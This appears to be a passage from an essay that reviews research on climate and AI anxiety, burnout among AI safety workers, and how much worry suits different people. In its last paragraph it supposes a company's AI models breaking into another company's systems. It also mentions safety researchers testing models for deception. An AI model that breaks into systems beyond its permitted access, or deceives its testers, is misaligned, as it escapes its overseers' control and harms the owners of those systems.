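Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) compared climate anxiety with wellbeing and action among 12,246 people in 32 countries. People with more climate anxiety had worse mental wellbeing in 31 countries and did more for the environment in 24, but were more active in environmental campaigns in only 12. So anxiety was linked more consistently to worse wellbeing than to action, particularly political action.

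These results are only correlational. Anxiety may lead people to act, but activists also read more bad news, which may make them anxious. Someone with an anxious temperament may worry about the climate along with everything else, in which case the climate didn't make her unhappy.

Action may also protect people from some of the harm. In a study of 284 American students and other young adults, Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) found that climate anxiety was associated with symptoms of depression, but the association was weaker among those who took part in collective action. It wasn't weaker among those who took individual action, such as recycling. This was a single survey too, and people who are already depressed may find it harder to join a campaign.

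An experiment gives better evidence about cause and effect, and it suggests that bad news does more to make people talk about a problem than work on it. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven interventions or a control group. A text meant to arouse negative emotions about climate change raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 per cent, more than any other intervention. But it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that paid for real trees.

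The climate findings may not apply to AI. The studies mostly measure actions such as saving energy and eating less meat, and individuals have no similar set of actions for preventing an AI catastrophe. Cancelling a chatbot subscription does very little. People can also see the effects of climate change in heatwaves and floods, and climate scientists agree on its cause, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely at all. The worry may also last for different lengths of time. Someone could live with climate anxiety for fifty years, while someone who expects AGI in 2028 may be able to tolerate two years of strain that would ruin her over ten. But she may find in 2030 that she was wrong about the date and has exhausted herself.

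### How anxious are people about AI?

Concern about AI is common and growing. Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of more than 3,400 American adults, in which 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports a steeper rise for people under 30, from 29 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2026, but doesn't name the survey.

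Pew's sample is good, but being more concerned than excited is more like a judgement than a worry. In *'I think I have AI anxiety'*, the doctor Blashki (2026) describes a patient who reported anxiety about AI but had a persistent unease that fell short of clinical anxiety. The therapy provider Thriveworks found that about one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety, according to Boston 25 News. That is a more direct measure of worry, but Thriveworks sells treatment for anxiety, and the article doesn't explain how the company chose its sample.

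Most of this concern is probably not about catastrophe. In a King's College London survey of 2,000 members of the British public, most expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (Computing, *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*). Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano found that most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse (PsyPost, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse according to new research*). Even when University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers which one thing about AI worried them most, only 3 per cent named existential risk (Intelligibberish, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, 2026). But a researcher who gave another answer might still have been very worried about extinction. The Intelligibberish article also appeared in April, before the Hugging Face attack alarmed many people in the field.

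One objection to talking about catastrophe is that it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, a figure from the science site Hayadan. SciTechDaily reports that people who read warnings about catastrophe remained just as alert to present harms. This is good evidence about attention, but it doesn't show how people felt a month later.

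There is little evidence on distress about catastrophe itself beyond therapists' accounts. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* reports that when Rachel Wood, a therapist, asked a workshop of psychologists in Oregon whether clients raised existential fears about AI, about half said yes. This shows that many therapists hear such fears, but it doesn't measure how many clients have them, and therapists who attend a workshop on AI may be more likely than others to notice these fears.

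The same article describes Emma Bastow, a 32-year-old mother of three with obsessive-compulsive disorder. After reading predictions of doom and stories about people using AI to make sexual images without consent, she thought about AI almost constantly for days. She felt that if she kept thinking about it, she would somehow be safe. Her therapist helped by reminding her that some things are outside her control and that worrying about them achieves nothing. This is almost exactly what Roon said, and it seems to have been good advice for her.

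But the same belief can make other people feel worse. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who compares distress about AI to depression about climate change, in which people sense that something is badly wrong but feel that any action would be futile. Bastow was exhausting herself by trying to control something in her head, but someone who is already despondent may need to hear that they can do something.

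### Strain among people who work on AI risk

People who work on AI risk spend much of their working day reading and talking about catastrophe. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* draws on a summer at Constellation, a workplace shared by many AI safety organisations, and reports "a fair amount of burnout" there. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, the psychotherapist Ivanov says that his clients in the field have problems particular to it besides despair about doom. His clients may not be typical of the field, though, because therapists mostly see people who are struggling.

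A comment on Halle's Effective Altruism Forum page cites some figures, though not very good ones, from a survey of about 80 people, some in AI safety and others in fields such as animal welfare. Of these, 68 per cent had difficulty switching off from work, 59 per cent reported burnout and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Even if the sample had been random, the burnout figure could easily be off by 11 points in either direction. Burnout may also have made people more willing to answer a survey about it, or less likely to answer because they were tired.

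The survey doesn't separate AI safety from other causes, and it has no comparison group. Lenny's Newsletter (2026) found that burnout among technology workers in general rose 11 points in a year, so some of the strain in AI safety may have nothing to do with fear of catastrophe. Long hours and short-term grants could also cause it. In *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a discussion, one participant argued that the threat of catastrophe makes the work unusually distressing and that the field needs its own support. That may be true, but nobody has shown that AI safety researchers are worse off than, say, cancer researchers on similar contracts.

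### How much concern, and for whom?

Members of the public who don't plan to do anything about AI have almost no reason, on the evidence, to worry about it repeatedly. The worry wouldn't lead them to act, and it may disrupt their sleep. They can still think that AGI is dangerous without dwelling on it. The therapists whom CBS News interviewed suggest limiting how much one reads about AI, and reading about it out of interest rather than to relieve fear. They should, however, tell themselves "I'm not going to work on this" rather than "nobody can do anything", which may be false and, if repeated to friends, could discourage someone who would have acted.

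Concern can prompt a citizen who is willing to vote or campaign to look up the candidates or go to a meeting. It is most likely to lead to action if she has found a measure she thinks would work. Since fear appeals did better with one-off actions, she might set up a monthly donation once instead of relying on fresh alarm every month. After that, reading another frightening forecast won't make her donation any larger. The tree-planting experiment suggests that many people post warnings but never do the duller work.

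The safety researcher needs to worry about narrower things, such as whether her test for deception might miss something, because she can go back and check it. Worrying about whether humanity will survive gives her nothing to check, and too much of it could drive her out of a small field. She should take exhaustion seriously even if she expects AGI soon, because that forecast may be wrong. But she shouldn't protect her mood by assuming her project will work. Believing that an action works helps people act, but it also makes them less likely to notice when it doesn't.

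An engineer who makes models more capable at a leading company probably has the best reason to stay somewhat uneasy. She can slow down, raise a concern, refuse a task or leave, and Kurth thinks anxiety is appropriate when someone faces a hard choice like this. The support for this is mostly philosophical argument and examples like Woolman, since nobody has run an experiment on AI engineers. If her unease leads her to investigate and she finds good reasons to think the work is safe, she can stop worrying until something important changes, such as her company's models breaking into another company's systems. If it fades because a manager reassured her or everyone around her seems relaxed, she has lost a feeling that might have led her to investigate, and she still doesn't know whether the work is safe.
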